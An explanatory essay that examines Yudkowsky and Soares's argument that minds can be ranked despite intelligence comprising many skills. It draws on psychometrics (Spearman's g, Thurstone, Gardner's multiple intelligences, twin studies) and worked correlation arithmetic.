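# Is intelligence one ability or many, and can one mind be smarter than another?

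## The question and the short argument for comparing minds

Intelligence is, roughly, whatever lets a person or an animal learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether it is one ability or many. The dispute also bears on everyday talk, because people often call one person smarter than another. Suppose a composer has a sister who writes novels, and each is better than the other at their own art. Neither is clearly smarter, because the two skills are different and nothing in the example settles how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. If even two siblings can be impossible to rank, the claim that some machine is smarter than a human being looks more doubtful still.

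The example comes from *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares work on the risks of artificial intelligence and argue that building AI far more capable than people would lead to human extinction. They concede that a meaningful comparison between the siblings may be hard when each is better at one thing. But if the composer is better at one thing and his sister is better at two thousand, they think it "a little silly" to insist that the two are equal, or that nothing can be said about how they compare.

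### Overlap and number

In the headline of that page, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that intelligence does consist of multiple skills, "but there's substantial overlap". They don't return to overlap in the text below, and argue instead from the number of skills on which one side leads.

Skills overlap when someone good at one tends to be good at others. That is a separate matter from how many skills one particular agent leads another on. Even if skills were unrelated, an agent who happened to lead on two thousand of them would have a strong claim to be smarter than an agent who led on one. A particular composer and novelist, meanwhile, might each lead on about half of the skills even if skills overlapped heavily.

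The two questions are still connected, because overlap between skills helps explain why one mind might lead another on nearly all of them. Take two people from the same population and 2,001 skills that vary independently. Each person has an even chance of leading on any given skill, so each can expect to lead on about a thousand. Fewer than one pair in a hundred thousand would split more unevenly than 1,100 to 901, and in practice a split of 2,000 to 1 would never occur. For that to happen, either the skills must be correlated or the two agents must differ in some way that gives one an advantage on nearly all of them. But overlap also makes a lopsided tally weaker evidence. If short stories, novels and screenplays all draw on the same talent, a lead on all three counts for less than leads on three unrelated skills.

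### The argument in premises

Written out in steps, the case runs like this:

1. Intelligence comprises many skills.
2. Those skills overlap.
3. When each of two agents leads on one skill, there may be no verdict on which is the smarter.
4. When one agent leads on a single skill and the other leads on a vast number, there is a verdict, and reaching it takes no exact scale of intelligence.
5. For practical impact, only practically important skills matter.
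6. AI systems are improving on an ever wider range of skills, and they will eventually surpass people on skills of great practical importance. (What comes after "and" is a forecast.)

Premise 1 is common ground. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, and they grant that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. This partly answers an objection from a September 2025 review in *The Atlantic*, quoted by David Stephen in Irish Tech News, that the book treats intelligence as "a discrete, measurable concept" and increasing it as a matter of resources and processing power. The objection about measurement fails, at least against the supplement. The objection about resources is harder to dismiss, since Yudkowsky and Soares say that adding computing hardware will sometimes be enough to make AI smarter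 and cite the last decade in support.

Premise 2, that skills overlap, is a matter for measurement, and the headline is all the support the supplement's answer gives it.

The step from the tie in premise 3 to the verdict in premise 4 leaves a gap, because nobody has said how many leads the verdict requires. This is less damaging than it sounds, since heaps exist even though no exact number of grains makes a heap. A more awkward problem is that a tally needs some way of counting skills, and *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* admits that it has no way of quantifying the range of challenges a mind can handle. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), by the same authors, gives a working definition of "smarter-than-human" AI as AI that would do better than the most competent humans in a fair comparison across a wide range of tricky tasks, with a few exceptions allowed.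 This definition has the same weakness, because most of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "fair" and "wide".

Premise 5 changes the question, probably for the better. An orchestra that wants a new symphony can easily choose between the siblings, because its purpose determines which skill matters. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can discuss the effects of AI without placing ChatGPT, humans and fruit flies at precise levels of intelligence. They also define superintelligence by a practical standard, as AI so far ahead that no individual or group of people could compete with it in "any practically important domain".

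The practical conclusion follows from premises 5 and 6 without any overall verdict on which mind is smarter. If a machine designs drugs or plans military campaigns better than anyone alive, the effects on the world are the same whether or not anyone calls it smarter than a person who writes better novels. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less say this in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, where they apply the word "intelligence" to capabilities, whatever processes inside the machine produce them. Premise 4 is about how to use the word "smarter" and does not by itself show what AI will do, so a reader who rejects it still has to face the forecast.

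The capabilities in this argument are prediction, which means anticipating what will happen, and steering, which means bringing about chosen outcomes. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* gives a narrow example of each. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost any individual does, and the chess program Stockfish steers a chessboard towards checkmate better than any human player. The numbers argument favours an ordinary adult over Stockfish, because the adult has thousands of skills and Stockfish has one. The argument is therefore not biased towards machines, and its result for an AI system depends heavily on the breadth of that system's skills.

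Premise 6 is about that breadth. Yudkowsky and Soares can support its observed part with a series of game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play checkers. The later program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, and a variant of its algorithm broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games. The rest of the premise is a forecast that AI will keep becoming more general until it is more general than people. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say when this will happen. In the summer of 2025 they guessed that the chatbot model GPT-5 was still less general at reasoning than a human child, a judgement that applies only to the systems of that summer.

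### Skill, ability, profile, correlation

A *skill* is competence at a kind of task, such as parallel parking or harmonising a tune. An *ability* is a disposition that supports several skills. A good ear, for example, helps a person to tune a violin, sing in parts and pick up a foreign accent. The National Research Council's *The Content Model* (2010), a chapter in a review of the US government's occupational database O*NET, makes much the same distinction. It defines an ability as a relatively enduring attribute that reflects someone's capability for a whole category of tasks, and says skills depend more on experience and practice. The reviewers also complained that O*NET's developers had never clearly defined "skill" and that users could easily confuse skills with abilities. The boundary between the two is not sharp, and much of the argument about how many abilities there are concerns cases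 near it.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference in their answer on general intelligence. Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her three routes, but Beth does better on every other journey, and also at avoiding traffic or laying out streets for another town. Alice has three skills, whereas Beth has something closer to an ability, and the number of skills it gives her depends on how many journeys are listed.

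A *profile* is the list of an agent's levels on many skills. The composer might score 9 out of 10 in music and 4 in novels, while the sister might score 3 in music and 8 in novels. A profile doesn't include a rule for adding these scores into a total.

A *correlation*, written *r*, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities vary together in a given population. At 1, they rise and fall together exactly along a straight line. At 0, a straight line is no help in predicting one from the other, and below 0, a high value of one tends to go with a low value of the other. In spring 2019, 37,688 Connecticut pupils in the 11th grade took the SAT, the American college admission test. According to the *SAT Suite of Assessments Administration Report*, their reading and writing scores correlated with their mathematics scores at 0.84. Noise in test scores lowers the correlation between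 them. The report's estimate with the noise removed is 0.90, which is about what one gets by dividing 0.84 by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities (0.95 and 0.92).

Two such pupils may split like the composer and the novelist, each ahead on one test. If the scores follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*, the same pupil leads on both tests in ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π of pairs. For *r* = 0.84 that is about 82%, so a little under one pair in five splits, compared with half of all pairs if there were no correlation. Even with a strong correlation and only two tests, there are therefore many pairs that nobody can rank.

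### Strength and other bundles

Two years before the supplement, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a fuller defence of the word "intelligence" in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He was answering the accusation that people who worry about AI believe in some pure essence of intelligence. He replied that concepts in general are bundles of useful correlations, and that "intelligence" needs to be no more than that.

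Alexander compares intelligence to physical strength. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, gripping and an open-ended list of similar tasks. People use one word for the whole list because someone who is better at one of these tasks is nearly always better at the others. That may not hold between Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, since Tyson might win at boxing and Schwarzenegger might lift more. In that case, the concept of strength is too loose to require that one of them be objectively stronger. "Intelligence" works the same way. Albert Einstein is smarter than a toddler because he beats the toddler at arithmetic, riddles and reading. There may be no answer to whether Einstein was smarter than Beethoven, since Einstein was better at physics and Beethoven was better at composing.

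Alexander also says that if arm strength had no correlation with grip strength, and neither had any with winning fights, "strength" would be a worthless concept and people should drop it. By the same reasoning, his defence of "intelligence" depends on evidence. He reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical SAT scores and compares it with one of 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. His SAT figure is lower than Connecticut's, but the two don't conflict, because a correlation can differ from one group to another. The SAT is weak support for the whole concept, though. Both halves are timed written exams on school material, so a correlation between them is little evidence about composing and novel-writing.

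When abilities tend to go together, a combined score summarizes the tested abilities and also helps predict untested ones. In *Hive Mind*, Garett Jones imagines putting a hundred male Army recruits through ten athletic events and adding up their points. Some individual recruits would be hard to compare, but the ten highest scorers would generally be a good deal stronger than the ten lowest. The best performers would usually also do better at lifting and carrying tasks that were not among the ten events.

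Alexander's essay supports the word "overlap" in Yudkowsky and Soares's headline, but it doesn't quite show that overlap produces verdicts like "Tyson is stronger than the grandmother." He is stronger because he beats her at everything on the list, and he still would if different kinds of strength were uncorrelated in other people. The correlations explain why one person beats another at everything often enough for "stronger" to be a useful word.

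### Three claims that people run together

Much of the confusion about intelligence comes from treating three claims as one, or as incompatible: an agent can have one ability without another, abilities correlate, and one agent is more capable overall than another.

A person can be strong in one mental ability and weak in another, and one brilliant writer who cannot do mathematics is enough to establish this. Abilities can still correlate across a population, so long as such writers are in the minority. Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. It is fair to marvel that the best chess player on earth scored no higher, or that a man selected purely for chess landed in the top one per cent. The early theorists of intelligence eventually reached a similar position. According to New Scientist (2011), Charles Spearman, who had championed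 a single general factor, came to accept subsidiary abilities, while Louis Thurstone, who had argued for seven separate ones, conceded that the general factor ran through them all.

A claim about overall capability compares two agents, and neither of the other claims settles it. If two skills were uncorrelated in a population, one person would still be ahead on both in half of all pairs. In Connecticut, where the correlation is strong, there are still some pairs in which each person is ahead on one skill. So we can't conclude from the composer and the novelist that nobody is ever smarter than anybody else, or use overlap to decide whether one of those two is smarter.

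A correlation found in one population also may not hold in another. Alexander lists reasons why mental skills correlate in people, including better schooling, better health and less exposure to lead, and none of these applies to a machine. He separately notes that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, beat its predecessors GPT-2 and GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. This pattern across AI models needs its own evidence, because pupils' test scores cannot show whether skills correlate in machines.

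## What it means for abilities to be separate

Psychologists who agree that intelligence comprises many skills can still disagree about how separate the underlying abilities are, because "separate" has at least four meanings. Two abilities may be statistically independent, so that knowing someone's level on one doesn't help predict their level on the other. An injury may be able to ruin one and spare the other. They may depend on different mechanisms, such as different muscles, genes or brain regions. And people may be able to train them separately, with practice at one doing little to improve the other.

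A person's two hands are separate in three of these senses but not in the fourth. Different muscles drive them, a broken wrist weakens only one, and a tennis player can build up one arm far more than the other. Yet the grip strengths of the two hands correlate strongly, as Alexander's figures showed, presumably because people who are large, young and healthy tend to have two strong hands. If everyone were the same size and age and equally healthy, the correlation would shrink, because it depends on how people differ from one another. The hands would be just as separate as before in the other three senses, which describe how one person is built.

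### Thurstone's seven abilities

In the 1930s, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone challenged Spearman's idea of a single general factor running through every test. He used factor analysis, a method for finding a smaller number of underlying dimensions, or factors, that could account for the correlations between tests. A test's *loading* on a factor measures how strongly the two are related. Thurstone looked for what he called simple structure, in which each test loads heavily on one or two factors and hardly at all on the rest. He arrived at seven primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

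The same correlations can support very different sets of factors. The loadings form a matrix L, with a row for each test and a column for each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the model's predicted correlations between tests are the off-diagonal entries of LLᵀ. Rotating the axes replaces L with LT, where T is a rotation matrix. Because TTᵀ is the identity matrix, (LT)(LT)ᵀ equals LLᵀ, so every predicted correlation stays the same. The data put some limit on how few factors can account for the correlations, but they don't determine which rotation to use.

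*A Multiple Factor Analysis of the Relationship Between Musicality, General Intelligence* (1939), a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, illustrates this choice. The researcher applied Thurstone's methods to ten tests of musical ability and extracted three factors. In his first rotation, pitch discrimination loaded heavily on a factor he had labelled "training", although earlier research had found that training barely improves it. So he turned the axes until the pitch test lay exactly on one of them, and he named the new factors pitch sensitivity, memory and perseveration (a tendency for impressions to linger). The new factors may well be better, but he preferred them because of the earlier research, not because of the correlations between his tests.

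The abilities Thurstone identified turned out to be related. He first tested university students, who vary less than the public does, and kept his factors at right angles, which forces them to be uncorrelated. When he later tested schoolchildren and dropped that constraint, the primary factors correlated. He then ran a factor analysis on those correlations and found a general factor at a second level.

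Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the verbal and number factors each load 0.6 on the general factor. They then correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A vocabulary test that loads 0.8 on the verbal factor and an arithmetic test that loads 0.8 on the number factor will correlate at 0.8 × 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.23. Someone who saw only that correlation might think the two tests had little in common, even though a general factor appears at the second level. Thurstone could accept that factor and keep his seven abilities, because distinct abilities can still be correlated.

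### Gardner's criteria

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued since 1983 that people have several intelligences. His list now has eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic (control of one's own movements), interpersonal (understanding others), intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalist (recognising and classifying things in nature). In *On the three faces of intelligence* (2002), he calls them "relatively autonomous" mental faculties. He objects that what people usually call intelligence is a mixture of the linguistic and logical skills that schools reward.

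Test scores were only a small part of his case. Gardner (2011), in *Frames of Mind*, a reissue of the 1983 book, first requires that an intelligence should let people solve problems, and find new ones, in ways that some culture values. He then weighs each candidate against eight criteria:

- Brain damage can isolate it.
- There are savants, prodigies or other people with an exceptional level of it.
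- It has identifiable core operations, such as sensitivity to pitch.
- It develops along a typical path towards expert performance.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- Experiments in psychology support it.
- Results from mental tests support it.
- People can encode it in symbols, as they do with musical notation.

A candidate does not have to meet all eight criteria, and Gardner admits that the decision takes judgement. For example, some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury but keep the rest of their sight, which is the kind of evidence he wants. He leaves face recognition off the list because cultures do not seem to value it highly. That may be a good reason not to call it an intelligence, but it has no bearing on whether the ability is separate. The total of eight intelligences therefore depends partly on which abilities Gardner thinks are worth counting.

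His criteria also mix different meanings of "separate". Most of them concern damage, mechanism or development, and only the one about mental tests deals directly with statistical independence. A theory could meet most of the criteria and still be wrong about whether people who are good with words tend to be good with numbers.

### Brain injury and savants

Suppose that after a stroke a patient fails at task A but still succeeds at task B. This doesn't prove that the tasks depend on separate abilities, because A may simply be harder, and mild damage to a single general system would then affect A first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, who fails at B but succeeds at A. Difficulty alone can't explain this pair of results, called a *double dissociation*, because A would have to be both harder and easier than B.

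Brain damage can affect music and language separately. The Soviet composer Vissarion Shebalin had strokes in the 1950s that left him with severe difficulty speaking and understanding speech, yet he went on composing and completed his fifth symphony. After damage to both sides of her brain, a patient known as C.N. could no longer recognise tunes she had known for years, but she spoke normally and could still recognise the words of songs. Composing and recognising a tune are different tasks, so the cases are not exact opposites. Even so, they make it hard to maintain that music and speech depend on all the same parts of the brain.

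Two abilities can use mostly the same machinery and still show a double dissociation, if each also depends on a small part of its own and those parts are damaged. The two patients also don't tell us how musical and verbal talent are related among healthy people. Learning that would require measuring both talents in many people, just as a doctor can treat many broken wrists without learning how left and right grip strength are correlated.

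People with savant syndrome have one remarkable skill alongside low general ability. Macmillan's *Theories of Multiple Intelligences*, a section of a psychology textbook, describes Kim Peek, who could read and remember a page in eight to ten seconds and memorised 9,000 books, but could not button his clothes. After a short helicopter ride over Singapore, the British savant Stephen Wiltshire spent the next five days drawing an accurate aerial view of the city from memory.

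Savants show that a person can reach an extraordinary level in one skill without high overall ability, but not how often this happens. Psychologists identify savants by the contrast between one skill and the rest, so a group of savants will always look like evidence against a correlation between abilities.

Peek's case also fits poorly with Gardner's theory. When someone asked him for Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, he gave a street address, and he had little grasp of abstract ideas. He could remember whole books but understood much less of them, though both abilities seem to belong under linguistic intelligence. If savants show how the mind is divided, its parts are much narrower than Gardner's eight intelligences.

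### Testing the eight intelligences

*Beyond g*, which Visser published in 2006 with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon, tested whether Gardner's eight intelligences are independent. Two hundred people took two tests for each intelligence, a separate test of general cognitive ability, and a personality inventory. For most of the intelligences, at least one of the two tests was nonverbal.

Visser found a positive manifold, meaning that the tests tended to correlate positively with one another, and a large general factor. If the intelligences were independent, tests from different domains should have been nearly uncorrelated. All of the purely cognitive tests correlated significantly with the measure of general ability, but the musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the two intrapersonal tests did not. The two tests with the highest loadings on the general factor were a mathematical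 reasoning test and a classification task from the naturalist domain. The naturalist result is particularly bad for the theory because Gardner had added naturalist intelligence to his original seven as a separate intelligence.

The musical result supports Gardner more than any other in the study, but with 200 people it doesn't establish much. In a sample of that size, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the true correlation were 0.2, about one such study in five would still find no significant result. So Visser's finding rules out a strong link between musical tests and general ability, but a weak one is quite possible.

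Gardner replied in the same issue of the journal. His long-standing answer to evidence of this kind appears in a passage of *Frames of Mind*, where he grants that almost every test of ability correlates at least a little with the others. But he won't take the correlations at face value, because he thinks most tests rely mainly on linguistic and logical skill, whatever they are supposed to measure. Someone good with words and logic would then do well on a written test of musical ability without being musical. *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind?*, an article from RIOT IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests, criticises the passage as dismissive.

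This worry is reasonable for written tests but much less convincing for a 2014 study by Mosing, Pedersen and colleagues. *Genetic Pleiotropy Explains Associations between Musical Auditory Discrimination and Intelligence* tested 10,537 Swedish twins aged 27 to 54 over the internet, though not all of them completed every test. In the pitch test, participants pressed a key to show whether the first of two plain tones was higher or lower than the second. They also had to find the altered note in a short random melody and judge whether two rhythms were the same. The intelligence test consisted of 24 visual puzzles. Apart from the instructions, none of the tests involved words, and the pitch test hardly involved logic either. Scores on the three musical tests still correlated with puzzle scores at between 0.23 and 0.29.

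Another difficulty for Gardner is that validated tests do not exist for all of the intelligences, as he concedes in *Are Some Intelligences Superior to Others?*, a post on his website. In the same sentence, he writes that any teacher knows that excellence in one intelligence does not predict excellence in another. Without such tests, he needs other evidence that the correlations are zero. Teachers' impressions are poor evidence, because a teacher may never notice a correlation of 0.25 but will remember the gifted pianist who failed mathematics.

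"Relatively autonomous" is a more cautious claim, and it may well be true. Klein argues in *Multiplying the Problems of Intelligence by Eight* that the theory faces a dilemma. The weak version holds only that people have different abilities that are partly distinct, which few psychologists would dispute. The strong version holds that the intelligences are independent, which Gardner's evidence does not support. Klein seems to be right about the strong version. The weak version is still worth stating to anyone who thinks a single score describes a person completely, but it gives no reason to doubt that abilities overlap.

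### The composer and the novelist

A correlation between 0.23 and 0.29 looks small partly because of measurement error. Mosing and colleagues put the reliability of the musical tests at 0.79 to 0.89 and that of the puzzles at 0.81. Correcting for this error, by the same method as for the SAT scores, raises the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.36. Even the uncorrected figures are close to the average of about 0.30 that Plomin and Deary (2014), in *Genetics and intelligence differences*, give for correlations among diverse cognitive and learning abilities. By that comparison, a good ear for music is not much more separate from reasoning than many mental abilities are from one another.

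The two abilities are separate enough that the person with the better ear is often not the one who is better at the puzzles. With a correlation between 0.23 and 0.29, the bell-curve formula used earlier for pairs of pupils gives this result in roughly 41 to 43 per cent of pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected with no correlation.

Twin studies can also help explain why the scores overlap. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If one twin's pitch score predicts the other twin's puzzle score better among identical pairs than among fraternal pairs, genes that affect both scores are a likely explanation. Mosing and colleagues found that such genes could account for the whole overlap between music and intelligence, with no significant contribution from the environment. In their model, one genetic factor influenced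 the puzzles and all three musical tests. A second influenced only the musical tests, and the model fitted significantly worse without it. The first factor made up about 42 per cent of the genetic variance in pitch, 49 per cent in rhythm and 32 per cent in melody.

An ear for music shares part of its genetic basis with reasoning, and part is its own. The genetic factors in such studies are statistical summaries, and nobody has traced them to particular genes or brain circuits. Mosing and colleagues suggest that attention and working memory may explain some of the overlap, since following a melody means holding it in mind. This explanation fits the pitch test less well, because people taking the test only compare two single tones.

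The old Cape Town thesis is unusually close to the case of the two siblings because its students took literary tests, which the Swedish twins did not. The 206 students, 60 of them in full-time musical training, took six intelligence tests, ten musical tests and three literary ones (reading comprehension, vocabulary and appreciation of poetry). The literary tests correlated with the intelligence tests at between 0.264 and 0.564. The musical tests had almost no relation to either group. Only 17 of the 60 correlations between music and intelligence were as high as 0.1. Even an ear for rhythm in music and an appreciation of poetry correlated at only 0.095.

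That is much lower than the Swedish figures. University students have already been selected academically, which narrows their range of intelligence and lowers correlations with it. The music students also tended to score lower on general intelligence than students of science, philosophy and literature. Pooling these musically able students with the others could hide a positive correlation that exists within each group. The literary correlations are probably too high, because vocabulary is a standard part of many intelligence tests, as the author pointed out, so some of the agreement was built in.

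Neither study measured composing or novel-writing, which take much more than hearing which of two tones is higher or having a large vocabulary. Toivainen (2021) lists a study, then under review, which found that creative expressiveness in children's writing predicted their later achievement at school, even after accounting for their intelligence and motivation. If that finding holds up, good writing draws on something that intelligence tests don't measure, much as a good musical ear does.

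In *Genetic and environmental influences on the phenotypic associations between intelligence, personality, and creative achievement*, de Manzano and Ullén (2018) compared twins' intelligence and personality with the creative accomplishments they reported in five artistic and two scientific domains. The correlations were modest, according to *Creative Achievement*, a later twin study by the Edinburgh psychologist Timothy Bates. Intelligence mattered more in the sciences, and openness to experience, a personality trait that includes curiosity and a taste for art, mattered more in the arts. PsyBlog's *How does personality predict success in writing, the visual arts, invention, music* quotes the researchers' explanation that science works under tighter constraints and requires more deliberate control, while art depends more on spontaneous association and emotion.

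Openness was the better predictor even in science. In the supplementary tables from de Manzano (2018), a regression for scientific achievement gives a *t*-statistic of about 17 for openness and about 11 for intelligence. Within a single regression, a larger *t* means a closer association. This matters for the siblings because talent for composing and talent for writing novels could overlap through personality, even if intelligence tests predicted neither very well.

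Data from the Johnson O'Connor Research Foundation, an American organisation that tests aptitudes, provide weak evidence of such an overlap. Writers as well as musicians tended to score higher on its tests of tonal memory, pitch and rhythm. But so did architects, doctors and professors, so general ability or education may explain the pattern.

Dutch researchers led by Anna Vinkhuyzen asked 1,685 pairs of twins aged 12 to 24 to rate their own competence in many domains, including music, writing, chess, mathematics and sport, according to *The genetic basis of music ability*, a research review. Heritability, the share of the differences between people that genetic differences account for, ranged from 0.32 to 0.71 for ordinary aptitudes and from 0.50 to 0.92 for exceptional talent. High heritability for both music and writing doesn't show whether the two abilities are separate, because the same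 genes could influence both or entirely different genes could influence each. Self-ratings are also a weak measure, because a teenager with a brilliant sister may underrate himself.

### Aptitude and years of practice

Composers and novelists have practised for years, so their achievements don't directly measure aptitude. Practice seems to matter surprisingly little for simple musical hearing. People who practise more score higher, but if practice were the cause, the twin who had practised more in an identical pair should have the better ear. In earlier analyses of the same Swedish twins, Mosing and colleagues found no causal effect of practice on musical discrimination. The tests did not cover playing or composing, so they don't show that practice is useless for either.

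Achievement depends much more obviously on practice. The Psychonomic Society's *Unlocking your inner Mozart* describes research by David Hambrick and Elliot Tucker-Drob in which genetic differences accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in how much people practised music. One explanation is that talented people enjoy practising more. Genetic differences in accomplishment were also larger among people who practised, so giving everyone the same lessons might widen the gap between them. Intelligence may have little to do with who keeps practising. *The role of Big Five personality domains and facets in musical sensibility* describes a twin study in which openness and a tendency to become absorbed in music predicted practice, but IQ did not once the researchers accounted for those two traits.

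Family matters too, at least for getting started. A study of American 11th-grade twins by Hilary Coon and Gregory Carey found that shared family environment usually influenced musical interests and activities more than genes did. For girls, it accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in performing outside school, and genes for only 10 per cent. The Dutch study found that shared environment had little influence, but it asked people to rate how good they were, and parents who pay for lessons may do more to get a child performing than to make her talented.

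The psychologist Anders Ericsson estimated that expert performance in music, chess and several other fields usually takes about ten years of intense daily practice, according to Macmillan's textbook. Someone who spends those years learning to compose can't spend the same hours learning to write fiction. Two siblings with identical aptitudes who chose differently at fifteen could therefore become a composer and a novelist, each poor at the other's work.

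## The general factor and why human abilities overlap

Across a population, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even though practice can make two siblings' skills very different. Premise 2 rests on this pattern. Charles Spearman, the English psychologist whose general factor Thurstone challenged, reported it in 1904 after comparing children's performance in several school subjects and in telling musical pitches apart. All his correlations were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Even English and music, the subjects closest to the work of the novelist and the composer, correlated at 0.51.

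Psychologists have since found the same all-positive pattern, called the positive manifold, with so many kinds of test and in so many populations that hardly anyone disputes it, though they still disagree about its cause. Spearman proposed that every test draws on one general ability, *g*, and on an ability specific to that test. If so, two tests correlate only through *g*, and their correlation should equal the product of their loadings on it. In his data, English has a loading of 0.803 and music has a loading of 0.646. Their product is 0.52, almost exactly the observed correlation.

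Anyone can check the idea without estimating loadings. For any four tests, r₁₃ × r₂₄ should equal r₁₄ × r₂₃, because both products contain the same four loadings. For classics, French, mathematics and music, in that order, the products are 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40 and 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42. The match failed in larger data sets that Cyril Burt and others assembled, where some pairs of tests correlated much more closely than a single shared factor allows. Any workable theory therefore needs narrower factors, whether or not it also keeps *g*.

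### Extracting a factor

Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, for a total of 4. The first *principal component* is the weighted sum of the four scores that has the largest possible variance when the squared weights add up to 1. Because all the correlations are equal, each test gets the same weight, ½. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10, and halving every score divides that by four, to 2.5. This is the first *eigenvalue* of the table of correlations. The other three eigenvalues are 0.5 each, so the first component accounts for 2.5 out of 4, or 62.5 per cent of the variance.

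That percentage is easy to misread, because even four unrelated tests would give a first component with 25 per cent of the variance. For *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, which falls towards *r* as the number of tests grows. A component also includes some of the variance specific to each test, whereas factor analysis models only the variance the tests share. In this example, factor analysis gives each test a loading of √0.5, or about 0.71, so the general factor accounts for 50 per cent of the total variance.

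The figures for humans are a little lower. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual share of the first component at 40 to 60 per cent, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts that of the general factor at 40 to 50 per cent. In one Scottish sample, the eleven subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, correlated at between 0.14 and 0.72. Their loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.48, for matching digits to symbols, to 0.83, for vocabulary, and the squared loadings average 48 per cent. These percentages are shares of the differences between people, not of any one person's mind. If everyone had the same scores, the general factor would have no differences to account for.

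### The hierarchy of abilities

Most psychologists now use a scheme that includes the narrower factors. In 1993 John Carroll published an analysis of more than 460 data sets, from which he identified three levels of ability (Floyd, 2013). Narrow, specialised abilities are at the bottom, broader ones are in the middle, and *g* is at the top. Psychologists later merged Carroll's scheme with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *Beyond Simple Averaging*, an article from July 2026, lists 16 broad abilities under *g* in the current version. One of them is fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It includes induction, the ability to find the rule in a set of examples, which psychologists often measure with puzzles made of shapes.

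Although the theory carries his name, Horn never accepted its top level, the general factor, which he regarded as a mixture of distinct abilities. The hierarchy can't settle that dispute because, as *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) argues, it describes how abilities cluster but doesn't explain why.

Carroll himself accepted that the general factor depends partly on which tests are in the battery. If it depended on them heavily, *g* would be little more than a by-product of the choice of tests. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) checked this in *Just one g* with 436 adults aged 18 to 79, most of them twins who had grown up apart, or the twins' spouses and relatives. All took three batteries with a total of 42 tests. The batteries' designers had different ideas of what mattered. One battery emphasises verbal knowledge and inductive reasoning, another emphasises patterns and nonverbal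 reasoning, and the third, the Wechsler scale, mostly uses free answers where the others use multiple choice. No task appeared in more than one battery, although each battery had its own vocabulary test.

Johnson and colleagues extracted a general factor from each of the three batteries separately and estimated the correlations between the factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A later study, *Still just 1 g* (2008), replicated the result with five batteries. The statistical model removes measurement error and anything specific to one test from these factors, so people's actual total scores would correlate less strongly. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that each battery has its own *g*.

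The study is less informative about the composer. To save time and avoid duplication, the researchers left out six tests from one battery, including those of auditory ability, originality and drawing. They also dropped a test of aesthetic judgement, which they considered not directly relevant to cognitive ability. The tests they kept varied in how strongly they were related to *g*. Working out relationships in a family tree had a loading of 0.85, while tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of only 0.31. Johnson and colleagues suggest that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability. They warn against treating the rest as noise, since parts of it also correlated across batteries.

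### What a correlation means for two people

The bell-curve formula used earlier for pairs of pupils can be derived geometrically. If *X* is the difference between two randomly chosen people's scores on test A, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, then their difference on test B, on the same scale, is *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)*Y*, where *Y* is independent of *X* and has the same bell curve. The point (*X*, *Y*) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre of the plane.

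The first person leads on A when the point falls in one half of the plane, and on B when it falls in another half, tilted from the first by an angle whose cosine is *r*. Each person leads on one test when the point falls in either of the two wedges covered by only one of these halves. Together the wedges take up arccos(*r*)/π of the plane, so the probability that one person leads on both tests is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. For the SAT correlation of 0.72 in Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay, it is about 76 per cent. So if all you know is that one of two pupils has the better verbal score, that pupil will also have the better mathematics score about three times in four.

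The odds improve when the gap is large. The table's last column applies the same assumptions to a very long list of skills in which each pair correlates at *r*.

| Correlation | Same person leads on both tests | Person two standard deviations ahead on one test also leads on the other | One of two people leads on at least 90% of many skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | almost never |
| 0.3 | 60% | 67% | 5% of pairs |
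| 0.5 | 67% | 79% | 20% of pairs |
| 0.72 | 76% | 93% | 42% of pairs |

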